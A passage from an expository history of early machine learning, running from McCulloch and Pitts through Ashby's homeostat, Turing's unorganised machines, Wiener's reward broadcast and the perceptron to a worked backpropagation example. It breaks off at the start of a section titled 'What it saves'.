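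In the 1920s McCulloch developed a psychological theory based on a smallest possible mental event, the "psychon", which either happened or didn't and which implied that its cause had happened. Around 1929 it occurred to him that nerve impulses could be these events. The evidence for the early theory is thin, since it consists of McCulloch's later recollections, and Piccinini finds inconsistencies in the dates. But all the accounts mention McCulloch's interest in applying logic to the brain.

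At Yale in the 1930s, McCulloch worked with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne. As Abraham (2002) describes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, they put a little strychnine on one spot of an animal's brain and recorded where else electrical spikes appeared. Sometimes strychnine on one area produced spikes in a second, but not the other way round, so the connections had a direction. McCulloch was also trying to write a logic of nerve nets, and got stuck on loops, where activity goes round in a circle and an event seems to be one of its own causes.

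McCulloch moved to Chicago in 1941, where Pitts belonged to a group that the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky had founded to do for biology what mathematical physics does for physics. The group had been writing equations for networks of nerve fibers for years before the 1943 paper, but it hadn't used logic. Pitts had already analyzed networks with loops, using equal time steps, and had posed the problem of constructing a network to produce a given pattern of activity.

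According to Abraham, McCulloch and Pitts met early in 1942 through a medical student, Jerome Lettvin, but McCulloch remembered meeting Pitts at Rashevsky's seminar in 1941. Pitts, a teenager who had run away from home, soon moved in with McCulloch's family. McCulloch said that Pitts did the difficult mathematics, including the treatment of loops.

Kay dates McCulloch's first meeting with Wiener to around 1941–42, and Pitts joined Wiener at MIT only in the autumn of 1943. So Wiener could have influenced the paper, but its main idea seems to predate McCulloch's acquaintance with him. McCulloch wrote in a 1943 letter that he had persisted with a logical theory largely because of discussions at Yale with the biologist Joseph Woodger and the logician Frederic Fitch. The paper's three references are all to works of logic, by Rudolf Carnap, by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, and by Bertrand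 Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. The paper mentions Turing but not Wiener.

The short reference list doesn't rule out Wiener's influence, and one sentence near the end sounds like him. McCulloch and Pitts write that a system shows purposive behavior if it responds to the difference between its inputs and some activity within a looped net so as to reduce that difference. This is negative feedback, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined it earlier that year. McCulloch knew their work. Piccinini quotes remarks from May 1943 in which McCulloch credited them with explaining purpose and promised that his own forthcoming work would explain the logical side of the mind.

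Wiener's group therefore probably contributed the remark about purpose, and the textbook's claim is too strong for the neuron itself. The remark is also the only place where the paper comes close to a measure of error, but McCulloch and Pitts did not connect it to their changeable connections, which strengthen whether or not any difference gets smaller.

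## Adaptation by trial and reward: Ashby, Turing and Wiener

In 1948 Ashby, Turing and Wiener each described a machine in which success or failure determines what changes, unlike in the nets of 1943. Ashby had built his, Turing tried his out on paper, and Wiener described his in a few pages of *Cybernetics*.

### The homeostat

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) begins with an example of ordinary learning. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, dab at it or walk almost into it. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby wanted to know what changes in the brain as the kitten learns, and why its behavior usually changes for the better.

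The puzzle is that a nerve cell cannot recognize a fire, and no one can judge the cell's activity in isolation. Ashby imagines a train driver who closes the throttle by bending an elbow. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens the throttle, so a nerve impulse that was right is now wrong. This is very close to the credit assignment problem, although Ashby didn't use the name.

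His answer was a machine called the homeostat, which he finished in March 1948. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water that has a voltage across it, so the angle of the magnet sets the unit's output current. Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself, through coils that push on the magnets. Moving one magnet therefore moves the others, and their movements in turn affect the first.

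Each connection between two units has a switch that can reverse the current and a dial that sets how much gets through, which together act as a positive or negative weight. Depending on the weights, the magnets either all return to the center after a push or, even if the push is small, swing farther until they reach their limits.

The operator can set these weights by hand or leave them to a uniselector, a rotary switch that advances one position at a time. Each unit has a uniselector with 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the center, a relay closes and that unit's switch advances once every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

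Ashby recorded a run with two of the units. Unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a weight that he set by hand, and unit 2 acted back on unit 1 through the uniselector in unit 1. At first the pair was stable. Then he reversed the weight he controlled. Both magnets ran away from the center, one passed its limit, and the uniselector moved on by one position. The new position happened to be a good one, and the magnets settled. Before the reversal, an upward movement of magnet 2 had pushed magnet 1 up, and now it pushed magnet 1 down. The machine had reversed one link to make up for Ashby's reversal of the other. When he reversed his weight again, the uniselector had to change three times before the pair was stable.

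In another run Ashby joined two magnets with a light glass fiber, which he hadn't thought of when he designed the machine. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fiber, the system became unstable again because the new weights worked only with the fiber in place.

### Two feedback loops

Ashby called a system like this ultrastable. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces his later definition, from 1960, of a system with two feedback loops. The first runs all the time between the machine and its surroundings. The second is much slower and changes the machine's settings only when certain important variables, such as an animal's body temperature, go outside their limits.

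In the feedback equation from earlier, the error is multiplied by 1 − k at each step, and the second loop can now change k. Suppose the limit is an error of 10 in either direction, and the switch's settings are k = −0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, in that order.

| Setting | Errors under this setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| k = −0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6, 11.4 | passes the limit, so the switch moves |
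| k = 2.5 | −17.1 | still outside, so the switch moves again |
| k = 0.5 | −8.5, −4.3, −2.1 | inside and shrinking, so the switch stays |

The first loop produces the errors along each row, and the second moves the machine from one row to the next. The second loop is a learning rule in the sense used so far, because experience changes a number that carries over to the next disturbance.

The first row shows a machine that corrects in the wrong direction. Halving k whenever the error grows was enough for a machine that overcorrects, but it would not help here, because half of −0.5 is still negative. Ashby's example is an automatic pilot connected to the wing flaps the wrong way round. An ordinary one makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its connections until it hit on some that leveled the plane. (Ashby adds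 that the homeostat isn't well suited to flying and would need a gyroscope.) A torpedo's designer has to know which way the rudder turns the nose, whereas Ashby's machine could find that out itself.

The machine finds a stable setting by luck, though, because the second loop replaces a bad setting with an unrelated one, without using the size or direction of the error. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, describes this process as Darwinian, with the switches supplying random variation and the surroundings selecting. Ashby also compared it to natural selection, and he thought its great advantage was that the designer needed to know so little. By his count, stabilizing a linear system of a thousand variables requires adjusting at least a thousand numbers correctly, whereas an ultrastable system of that size needs only about six specifications.

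The designer still has to choose the limits, and the machine will keep any behavior that stays inside them. Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, tried this with a small wheeled robot that had to keep within range of a lamp. If the light became too dim, or a motor reached its limit, the robot drew new random weights. A set of weights counted as stable if it lasted a minute. The robot found many stable sets, and many of them made it spin on the spot, which keeps the light constant. Battle was more interested in a solution that drove the robot backwards around the lamp every 6.7 seconds, but the rule did not favor this kind of solution over spinning.

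### What Ashby thought was wrong with it

Ashby devoted a chapter to the homeostat's failures. He welcomed some of them, because he aimed to copy the brain and thought animals fail in the same situations. A machine with badly placed limits doesn't react to danger, and neither do people who feel no pain. One medical report described a seven-year-old girl who had leaned calmly against a hot stove while her skin burned. The homeostat also can't avoid a disaster that comes without warning. Birds have the same weakness, and a cat depends on it when stalking them. These similarities are weak evidence that brains work as the homeostat does, since almost any machine that learns from warning signs would fail in the same cases.

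The machine had two other shortcomings. It did not improve gradually, as a puppy does when it gets steadier on its legs day by day. In one run, three attempts failed completely and the fourth succeeded completely. The machine also kept no information from settings that failed, so the tenth random setting was no more likely to work than the first.

The homeostat also usually loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, and has to start again from nothing if the first returns. Ashby points out that learning two times three doesn't make a child forget two times two.

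### Turing's random networks

Turing, who had told Ashby in a 1946 letter that a computer could try out behavior and keep or reject it, approached the problem through logic. One of his several types of unorganised machine, the A-type, is a network of simple units connected at random. Each unit receives signals from two others and outputs 0 if both signals were 1 a step earlier, and 1 otherwise. Logicians call this operation NAND, for "not and", and circuits made only of NAND units can compute any logical function.

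An A-type has no convenient place for a teacher to intervene, so Turing defined the B-type. It is an A-type in which every connection passes through a device made of three more units. Two of these units form a memory. Each reverses the other's signal, so if one is at 0 and the other at 1, they stay that way. The third unit combines the memory's output with the signal on the connection. If the memory supplies a 1, the device reverses the signal. If it supplies a 0, the device always outputs 1, which in effect cuts the connection. A teacher can organize the network by setting the memories.

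Turing wrote that a B-type with enough units could be made to do any job, and could even become a universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other, within the limits of its storage. He left out the proof. Copeland and Proudfoot found that these claims are false for B-types as he defined them, and they suggest exclusive-or as the function to test. The reason the claims fail is clear from what a single unit can do once a device sits on each of its two connections, which carry messages x and y.

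| Device on x | Device on y | What the unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| reverses | reverses | x or y |
| reverses | cuts | x |
| cuts | reverses | y |
| cuts | cuts | always 0 |

An active input can turn a unit on but never off, whichever settings the teacher picks. Networks of these units have the same limitation, whatever their size. Exclusive-or needs the second input to turn the output off when the first is active, so no fixed settings will produce it.

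Copeland and Proudfoot suggest putting two devices in a row on every connection. Reversing a message twice restores it, so the units can work as ordinary NAND units again. Craig Webster, who had written a simulator of B-types for them with his brother Bruce, objects in Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*. He thinks it absurd to add six units to a connection so that it can behave like a plain wire, when Turing could have left some wires plain. Webster's own exclusive-or network mixes plain and interrupted connections. He also complains that a later article by Copeland and Proudfoot, in Scientific American, presented the double device as Turing's own and didn't mention the flaw.

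Webster's other objection concerns the memory, which has four possible states because its two units can also start both at 0 or both at 1. Each unit then reverses the other at every step, so they flip back and forth forever, and the device alternates between reversing and cutting. Copeland and Proudfoot describe this alternation as needing outside interference, but Webster is right that it happens by itself, and Turing listed it among the conditions a connection can have. It doesn't remove the B-type's limitation, however, because each unit still computes one of the four functions in the table at every step.

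The greater difficulty is finding good settings, since Turing had no learning rule for his B-types. Trying every combination isn't practical, because a B-type made from only 100 original units has 200 connections. Even if the device on each connection could only reverse or cut its signal, there would be 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to set them.

In Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain*, Webster proposes a genetic algorithm, which breeds many random networks and lets the better ones have more offspring. Turing's report mentions a "genetical" search of this kind. To get a network that adds two binary digits, for example, Webster would score each candidate from 0 to 4 by how many of the four sums it gets right. Teuscher (2002) has also trained Turing's machines with evolutionary algorithms. The homeostat had no partial scores, because a setting either kept the magnets within their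 limits or didn't.

### Pleasure and pain on paper

Turing's P-type machine is not a network. It is a table of rules with gaps in it, and it has two special inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified version of his example with five states:

| State | Entry | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | A |
| 2 | 0, definite | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
| 4 | blank | A |
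| 5 | 1, definite | B |

In each state the machine performs the action, then finds its next state by doubling its present state number, adding 1 if the entry is 1, and taking the remainder after dividing by 5. From state 2, with an entry of 0, it goes to state 4. If the entry is blank, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it in tentatively. Pain erases all tentative entries, and pleasure makes them definite.

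Suppose a trainer wants the machine to alternate between B and A, and it starts in state 2.

1. It does B and goes to state 4.
2. It does A, picks 0 at random, writes it in tentatively and goes to state 3.
3. It does B, follows the tentative 1 and goes back to state 2.
4. It does B again. The trainer sees two Bs in a row and gives pain, which blanks the entries for states 3 and 4.
5. It goes to state 4 and does A, picks 0 again, goes to state 3 and does B.
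6. This time it picks 0 in state 3, which takes it to state 1, where it does A. It picks 0 there too, and returns to state 2 and B.
7. The trainer has now seen B, A, B, A, B and gives pleasure. The entries for states 1, 3 and 4 become definite, and the machine alternates forever.

The machine has learned from a reward signal, by a rule that Turing wrote down exactly. But the signal is crude. At step 4, pain erased the wrong entry, the 1 in state 3, but also the correct 0 in state 4. Pleasure can instead preserve wrong entries. If the trainer had given it after the first three actions, B, A, B, the wrong 1 in state 3 would have become definite. The machine would then have repeated B, A, B forever, because pain cancels only tentative entries.

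In this example the machine had to pick 0 in both state 4 and state 3, so a fresh attempt had one chance in four of success. If a task needed twenty such picks and the trainer judged them only at the end, success would take about a million attempts on average. A good trainer responds earlier. At step 5, pleasure given as soon as the machine did B in state 3 would have fixed only the 0 in state 4. In this way the trainer can build up the behavior one entry at a time, as long as he understands the table well enough to know when to step in.

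That explains why the method disappointed Turing, who didn't think it was enough like teaching a child. He did organize a P-type with an added memory tape into a universal machine on paper, and in 1950 he wrote that he had "succeeded in teaching it a few things".

### Wiener's broadcast of pleasure and pain

Wiener tried to explain the conditioned reflex, the kind of learning in the example of the bell and the food. He noticed that such responses tend to help the animal, and proposed that each process in the nervous system has an "affective tone" on a scale from pain to pleasure. A mechanism he called a totalizer would add up the recent tones and send the result back to the whole system.

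If the total is rising, the message lowers the thresholds of only those processes that are active when it arrives, so they will happen more easily in future. If the total is falling, the message raises their thresholds. The change lasts until a later message alters it. The message also shifts the tone of each active process towards the total, so a process that often accompanies pleasure becomes a source of pleasure itself.

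The totalizer does not need to identify which process caused the change in tone. Suppose a dog has two processes, one that releases saliva and one that twitches an ear, and each is active at random half the time when food arrives. Saliva makes food easier to swallow, so the total tone rises whenever there is saliva and falls otherwise. Let each message change a threshold by 1.

| Active processes | Total tone | Saliva threshold | Ear threshold |
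|---|---|---|---|
| saliva only | rises | −1 | 0 |
| saliva and ear | rises | −1 | −1 |
| ear only | falls | 0 | +1 |
| neither | falls | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | −2 | 0 |

The ear is sometimes credited and sometimes blamed for results it didn't cause. The credit and blame cancel out on average, while the saliva process becomes easier to start. A single message sent to every process can therefore separate a useful process from a useless one, if it is repeated often enough.

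Wiener called these messages "to whom it may concern". He compared them to an emergency warning in a mine, where somebody releases a strong-smelling gas into the air intake instead of telephoning each miner. He suggested that hormones might do the same job in the body, but admitted that this was pure fancy. He claimed only that the conditioned reflex could work this way.

Wiener thought a computing machine could learn by the same means. A message could permanently change the grid bias of a vacuum tube, a voltage that sets how much input makes the tube fire. His proposal therefore included the adjustable thresholds that Turing's networks lacked and a signal to adjust them. He didn't say how large the changes should be, how the totalizer should add up the tones, or what the processes would be in a machine. He left a fuller account of learning apparatus to the engineers.

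Of the three designs, Wiener's is the most like present-day training by reward. In that training too, a single score for a whole answer changes the probability of every token choice in it, including the poor ones. An answer that scores better than usual corresponds to a rise in Wiener's total. Engineers also often train a second network to estimate reward, which resembles Wiener's idea that a process can acquire a tone of its own.

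Inside the network, backpropagation works out a separate change for each weight, whereas Wiener's scheme sends the same message to every active process, whatever its share in the result. The tones could also reinforce themselves, because a process that has become pleasant raises the total that made it pleasant, and Wiener describes nothing that would stop this.

Wiener saw that the signal an animal learns from is separate from the animal's welfare. A species whose pleasures lead it to disaster will die out, but until then its members will keep learning from those pleasures in the same way. The girl at the hot stove and Battle's spinning robot both had the wrong signal.

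### How long a random search takes

Ashby knew that his method would fail in a large system, and he calculated how badly. He began with a machine that has to cope with several environments. He had shown that a homeostat could do this by repeatedly reversing one of its weights while it ran. Its switches moved until they reached a setting that was stable with the weight in either direction, and then stopped. Someone training a neural network on mixed data also wants one set of weights that suits all of the data.

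Suppose each random setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and a machine with one environment takes a second on average to find a good setting. With two environments, the chance that a setting suits both is one in a hundred, so the search takes ten seconds. Three environments take 100 seconds, and twenty take 10¹⁹ seconds, or 3.2 billion centuries, as Ashby says.

If a machine has 100 parts, each with an even chance of being right, and draws all of them afresh every second, the chance that they are all right together is one in 2¹⁰⁰. The average wait is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years. If each part instead keeps its setting once it is right while the others go on trying, about 50 parts are still wrong after one second and about 25 after two, and the last one comes right after about eight seconds on average.

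Ashby did this calculation for 1,000 variables, each with a chance p of one half in any second. He gave a formula for the wait in each of three arrangements, but two of his printed times don't match his formulas.

| Arrangement | Formula | Ashby's figure | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must come right in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | the same |
| One after another | N/p | about 8 minutes | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
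| Each on its own | about 1/p | about half a second | 2 seconds |

Ashby seems to have multiplied by a half in the last two rows where he should have divided. The formula in the last row is also too low, because it gives the average wait for a single part, and the slowest of 1,000 parts takes about 11 seconds. He partly admits this by calling the wait difficult to specify. His next example contains a similar mistake. Somebody watches passing cars for a number plate ending in 0, then one ending in 1, and so on up to 9. Ashby says this will take about fifty cars, but each digit takes ten cars on average, so the answer is a hundred. If the ten cars have to come one directly after another, it takes ten billion. None of these mistakes affects his argument, because the gap between minutes and 10²⁹¹ centuries is so large.

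An animal's brain therefore can't work like a big homeostat. If we had to wait for one random change to give us all our adult abilities at once, Ashby wrote, "we would wait for ever".

A faster computer would not have helped much. A machine that tried a billion settings a second instead of one would still need about 4 × 10¹³ years for the 100 parts, which is thousands of times the age of the universe, and each added part doubles the time.

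A broadcast signal like Wiener's does much better if it is graded. Suppose the 100 parts still change at random, but after each trial every part receives a score equal to the number of parts that were right. The average score is one point higher when a given part is right than when it is wrong. Random changes in the other 99 parts make the score vary by about five points either way, so it takes around 400 trials to detect the one-point difference with reasonable confidence. All the parts can use the same 400 trials, which take less than seven minutes at one trial a second.

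The number of trials grows by about four for each added part. That is much better than doubling, but a network with a billion weights would still need four billion trials to find out which way to move each weight once. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that each part contributes separately to the score. If the only signal is whether all 100 parts are right, as it was for the homeostat, the broadcast is useless, because the signal is "failure" every time and there is nothing to compare.

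### Ashby's remedy

Ashby looked for a way to let each part of a machine keep the settings that worked for it. In the simplest version, the machine consists of many small ultrastable systems with no connections between them, so a change in one doesn't disturb the rest. Each has its own limits and finds its own settings. The machine can improve gradually, since any number of its parts can be adapted at a given time, and it keeps old adaptations while it finds new ones. It therefore avoids both of the failures that had troubled him in the homeostat.

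Ashby found something similar in a sea anemone. The zoologist George Parker fed one from one side of its mouth, alternating bits of meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side rejected the paper. When Parker switched to the other side, the tentacles there had to learn this from the beginning. Crystals grow on a similar principle, since billions of molecules would never fall into place at once but can join one at a time.

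Complete separation is too simple for a brain, however. A cat that stalks a bird has to coordinate its eyes and legs, and a machine made of unconnected parts can't do that. Ashby therefore wanted systems between the two extremes, with parts that are connected at some times and independent at others. He thought this would happen if many of the variables, which he called part-functions, stayed constant for much of the time and changed only under certain conditions. While a variable is constant, it passes no disturbance on to its neighbors, and the system splits into smaller pieces that can adapt separately. Somebody learning to drive, for example, finds at first that changing gear makes the car swerve towards the pavement, but with practice steering and changing gear become independent. The rest of *Design for a Brain* works out how such systems behave.

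This replaces one impossibly long search with many short ones. It works if each part can detect its own success, as a homeostat unit does when its magnet stays near the center. But Ashby had begun the book by arguing that a part's success often can't be judged in isolation. His example was chewing, in which the right movement of the tongue depends on whether the teeth are opening or closing.

Inner units in a network are usually in the same position as the tongue. In the exclusive-or net built from threshold units, C should fire when A is active without B, and D when B is active without A. If C fires for any other input, the output may be wrong, but it may also be wrong because D misfires or E has the wrong connections. C has no limits of its own to stay within, and a signal that the answer was wrong doesn't indicate whether C should change, or in which direction.

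## How the inner layers of a network came to be trained

Ashby's remedy required each part of a machine to detect its own success, which an inner unit can't do. Wiener had suggested sending one signal of success or failure to every part. In 1954 B. G. Farley and W. A. Clark of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried a scheme much like this on a computer.

### One signal for the whole net

Clark and Farley (1955), in *Generalization of Pattern Recognition in a Self-Organizing System*, describe nets of 16 threshold units, eight for input and eight for output. Each unit had a 0.75 probability of connecting to any other, and each connection had a weight from 0 to 15. The net received one of two patterns, with either the first four input units on or the last four. Its output was the difference between the numbers of units firing in the two halves of the output group. The first pattern was supposed to lower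 this output and the second to raise it.

The computer ran the net inside a feedback loop, presenting the first pattern whenever the net's output was above zero and the second whenever it was below. A trained net would therefore bring its output back to zero. To train the net, the program forced the output away from zero, waited for it to return, and then forced it the other way.

At every moment of the run, the program checked whether the output had just moved in the right direction. If it had, the program added 1 to every weight that had helped to fire a unit, and if it had moved in the wrong direction, the program subtracted 1. The program never checked how each unit had affected the output, so it often changed a weight the wrong way. Clark and Farley relied on these mistakes to cancel out over time, as mistakes had for the dog's ear and saliva, and called the effect "statistical cooperation".

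A typical net learned the task in about five minutes, though a few never did, which Clark and Farley attributed to unlucky random connections. Nets also learned when the program randomly flipped each input digit with a probability of up to a quarter. Clark and Farley then switched off the learning and presented all 256 possible input patterns, of which the net had trained on two. The nets tended to sort the new patterns by which half of the pattern had more units on. Single nets made many errors, so Clark and Farley let three nets vote. Of the 74 patterns in which one half has at least two more units on than the other, the vote sorted about two thirds correctly and put none in the opposite class.

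The experiment shows that a broadcast signal can train a small net, which can then handle patterns it has never received. It doesn't show that the signal can train inner units, because every unit in these nets belonged to the input or the output group.

### The perceptron's rule

Copeland and Proudfoot note that Farley and Clark's rule resembles the ones Frank Rosenblatt went on to study. In *The Perceptron* (1958), Rosenblatt offered his machine as a model of how the brain stores and organizes information. Its light-sensitive units connect at random to a layer of threshold units, which connect to the output units through adjustable weights. The random connections never change, so only the last layer learns.

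An output unit answers 1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 otherwise. If the answer is right, the weights stay as they are. If it is wrong, each weight changes:

new weight = old weight + right answer × input

This rule ignores the size of the error, unlike the Widrow–Hoff rule. Suppose a unit with two switches should output 1 only when both are up. Its sum is c + ax + by, where x and y are 1 for up and −1 for down, and the weights a, b and c start at zero.

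| x, y | Right answer | Sum | Unit's answer | c, a, b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, wrong | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 1, wrong | 0, 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 2 | 1, wrong | −1, 1, 1 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | −3 | −1, right | −1, 1, 1 |

With the last set of weights, the unit gets all four cases right.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if some set of weights gets every case right, the learning rule will find a working set after a finite number of mistakes. The proof compares two quantities that grow as the mistakes add up.

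Weights that work can be scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The smallest distance between zero and any of the sums they produce is m. Their agreement with the current weights is the total after multiplying the two sets pair by pair and adding the products. Every correction raises the agreement by at least m, so after N mistakes it is at least N × m.

The length of the current weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, grows more slowly. The rule makes a correction only when the current sum is on the wrong side of zero, so each correction adds at most the sum of the squared inputs to the squared length. Here that is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, counting the constant input for c. After N mistakes, the length is therefore at most √(3N). The agreement can't be greater than the length, so:

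N × m ≤ √(3N), and therefore N ≤ 3 / m²

In the example, the weights −1, 1, 1 work, and scaling them makes m equal to 1/√3. The rule can make at most nine mistakes, and it made three.

### What one layer can't learn

The theorem applies only if some set of weights works. None works for exclusive-or, because the perceptron's output unit computes the same kind of sum as Adaline. If we run the rule anyway, the weights go from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, −1, then to 2, 0, 0, then to 1, 1, 1, and back to 0, 0, 0. They repeat this cycle forever.

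A single threshold unit can compute every Boolean function of two inputs except exclusive-or and its negation, but the fraction it can compute falls very quickly as inputs are added.

| Inputs | Possible functions | Functions one unit can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 |

Rosenblatt's random layer partly solves this problem. If it contains two inner units like those in the McCulloch–Pitts net for exclusive-or, the output unit can learn to combine them. But useful inner units turn up only by chance, and for a large picture the number of possible inner units is enormous.

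### Training two layers before 1970

Widrow's group did the reverse of Rosenblatt and trained the first layer while keeping the second fixed. Their Madaline (short for "many Adalines") took a majority vote of several Adalines. If the vote was wrong, the machine adjusted the units whose sums were closest to changing sign. Suppose three units have sums of 0.2, −0.1 and −2, and the right answer is 1. The vote is two to one for −1, so the machine adjusts the unit at −0.1, which needs the smallest change. This works because the second layer is a majority vote, in which raising any unit's sum can't move the answer away from 1. If the second layer had adjustable weights, raising a unit's sum might make the answer worse.

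Rosenblatt tried to train both layers with what he called a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", which he described in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962). Yuxi Liu explains in *The Backstory of Backpropagation* that it shared little with the modern method except the name. It used rules of thumb to turn errors at the output into made-up errors for the inner units. Rosenblatt also found that the first layer had to change much more slowly than the second, or the system would become unstable and learn more slowly.

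The most detailed attempt came from R. A. Stafford, an engineer at the Philco Corporation, who spoke at a symposium at the California Institute of Technology in November 1963. Garvey (1963) edited the talks as *Self-Organizing Systems, 1963*.

Stafford began by allowing only positive weights between units. Turning on any inner unit can then only push the final output up, so every inner unit should move in the direction the output needs to move. With this restriction, the network may need up to twice as many units.

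Stafford still had to choose which units to change. Suppose the output should be 1 but is −1. His procedure was:

1. Add the same extra amount, called the bias, to every unit's sum, and raise it until the final output is right.
2. Lower the bias slowly, so that units drop back to −1, usually one or a few at a time.
3. When the final output goes wrong again, find the unit whose sum has just reached zero. That unit caused the change, so correct its weights with the perceptron rule.
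4. Keep lowering the bias and correcting units until it reaches zero.

This method assigns credit, since it changes a unit only after showing that the unit affects the answer. It needs very little extra equipment because every unit receives the same bias and the same signals. However, it handles only one output. With two outputs that need to move in opposite directions, a change that helps one may harm the other.

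Stafford had no theory to show that the procedure would work, and he hadn't yet simulated all of it. On an IBM 7090, he tried a simpler version. Of the units whose sums were on the wrong side of zero, it changed the one closest to zero, without checking whether that would fix the output. The network had six inputs, ten units in the first layer, eleven in the second, and a final unit that took a majority vote. It went through all 64 possible inputs repeatedly until it got every one right. Stafford then removed the connections between the layers, so that all 21 units voted and only one layer learned. The table gives the average number of mistakes over three runs. A perfect learner would make about 32, because it would have to guess the answer to each of the 64 inputs once.

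| Function to learn | Two trained layers | One trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| One that a single unit can compute | 45 | 43 |
| Random function B | 86 | 114 |
| Random function C | 82 | 85 |
| Parity | 57 | 54 |

Parity, the six-switch version of exclusive-or, is true when an odd number of switches are up. The networks learned it easily, six years before the book that people often credit with showing that perceptrons can't learn it. But Stafford's two-layer network had about 250 weights for 64 cases, and he never tested it on cases it hadn't trained on, so it may only have memorized the answers.

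Stafford called the comparison "chastening" because training the second layer hardly helped. In a smaller network of 12 units, the connections between layers made learning worse. He found that a few units, often just one, received nearly all the changes. He proposed making overused units respond less to the bias.

Other researchers also failed to find a way to train the inner layers. Nils Nilsson, who worked on neural networks at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1960s, remembered the group's leader, Charles Rosen, sitting in his office and testing new schemes by hand on yellow pads, but none of the schemes worked. Widrow later said that his group would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

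### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) examined how much of a picture the first-layer units must cover in machines like Rosenblatt's, which had a fixed first layer and a trained second one. To compute parity, at least one unit must cover the whole picture. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece requires units that cover more points as the picture grows. These results hold for any learning rule, because they limit what the machine can compute even with the best possible weights.

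Minsky and Papert's proofs about the limits of perceptrons don't apply to networks whose inner layers also learn. They only guessed that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile", and they presented checking this guess as a research problem.

Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, rejects the popular story that exclusive-or came as a shock. McCulloch and Pitts had shown how to build such functions in 1943, and Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis described networks that computed many of them. The hard problem was getting a network to learn such a function without somebody designing the inner units, and by 1969 nobody in the field had a good general solution. Liu attributes the decline in research partly to money moving to other kinds of AI and to the deaths of McCulloch and Pitts in 1969 and Rosenblatt in 1971.

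### Why the units had to change

Rosenblatt, Widrow and Stafford all used units whose output jumps between two values. If an inner unit's weighted sum is −0.3, raising one of its weights a little might bring the sum to −0.29, but the unit still outputs −1 and nothing later in the network changes. The slope of the loss is therefore zero for almost every inner weight, and gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged. Adaline avoided this problem because Widrow and Hoff measured the error on the sum itself, before the jump, which is possible only for units whose correct output is known.

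The solution is to use units whose output changes gradually. Yuxi Liu guesses that the 1943 model of the neuron delayed this step, because researchers believed that real neurons either fire or don't. Paul Werbos, who developed backpropagation for neural networks in the early 1970s, recalled about two decades later that he had taken the idea of graded units to Minsky, who refused to contradict the biologists. Rosenblatt's 1962 book included units with continuous outputs, but he didn't use gradient descent on them.

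### Backpropagation by hand

An example network has two inputs, A = 1 and B = 2, two inner units, C and D, and one output. The inner units use a function common today, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output is a plain weighted sum. The right answer is 1.5, and the loss is the squared error.

The forward pass computes the output:

C = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

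D = 1 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

output = 2 × C − 1 × D = 2.5

The error is 1, so the loss is 1. The backward pass then works from the loss towards the inputs.

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is twice the error, which is 2.
2. The weight from C to the output multiplies C's value of 1.5, so its slope is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The weight from D has a slope of 2 × 0.5 = 1.
3. Raising C by a small amount raises the output by twice as much, because C's weight is 2. The slope of the loss with respect to C is therefore 2 × 2 = 4. D's weight is −1, so its slope is 2 × (−1) = −2.
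4. The weights into C now need only C's slope and their own inputs. The weight from A has a slope of 4 × 1 = 4 and the weight from B has 4 × 2 = 8. In the same way, the weights into D have slopes of −2 and −4.

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 changes all six weights:

| Weight | Old value | Slope | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to output | 2 | 3 | 1.97 |
| D to output | −1 | 1 | −1.01 |
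| A to C | 0.5 | 4 | 0.46 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 8 | 0.42 |
| A to D | 1 | −2 | 1.02 |
| B to D | −0.25 | −4 | −0.21 |

A new forward pass gives C = 1.3, D = 0.6 and an output of about 1.96. The loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.21.

The output was too high, so the weights into C go down, and those into D go up because a larger D lowers the output. Stafford had to ban negative weights to avoid the question of whether to raise or lower a weight, but here the multiplication gives the sign. The method saves work in step 4. The slope for B's weight into C is the product of three factors, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which come from the loss, C's weight and B's value. The first two are also factors in the slope for A's weight into C, so the backward pass multiplies them once and uses the result twice.

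When an inner unit affects several units in the next layer, its slope is the sum of their slopes, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A curved function adds another factor, which is how steeply the unit responds at its present sum. If C's sum had been negative, this factor would have been zero, and the weights into C would not have changed on this example.

### What it saves

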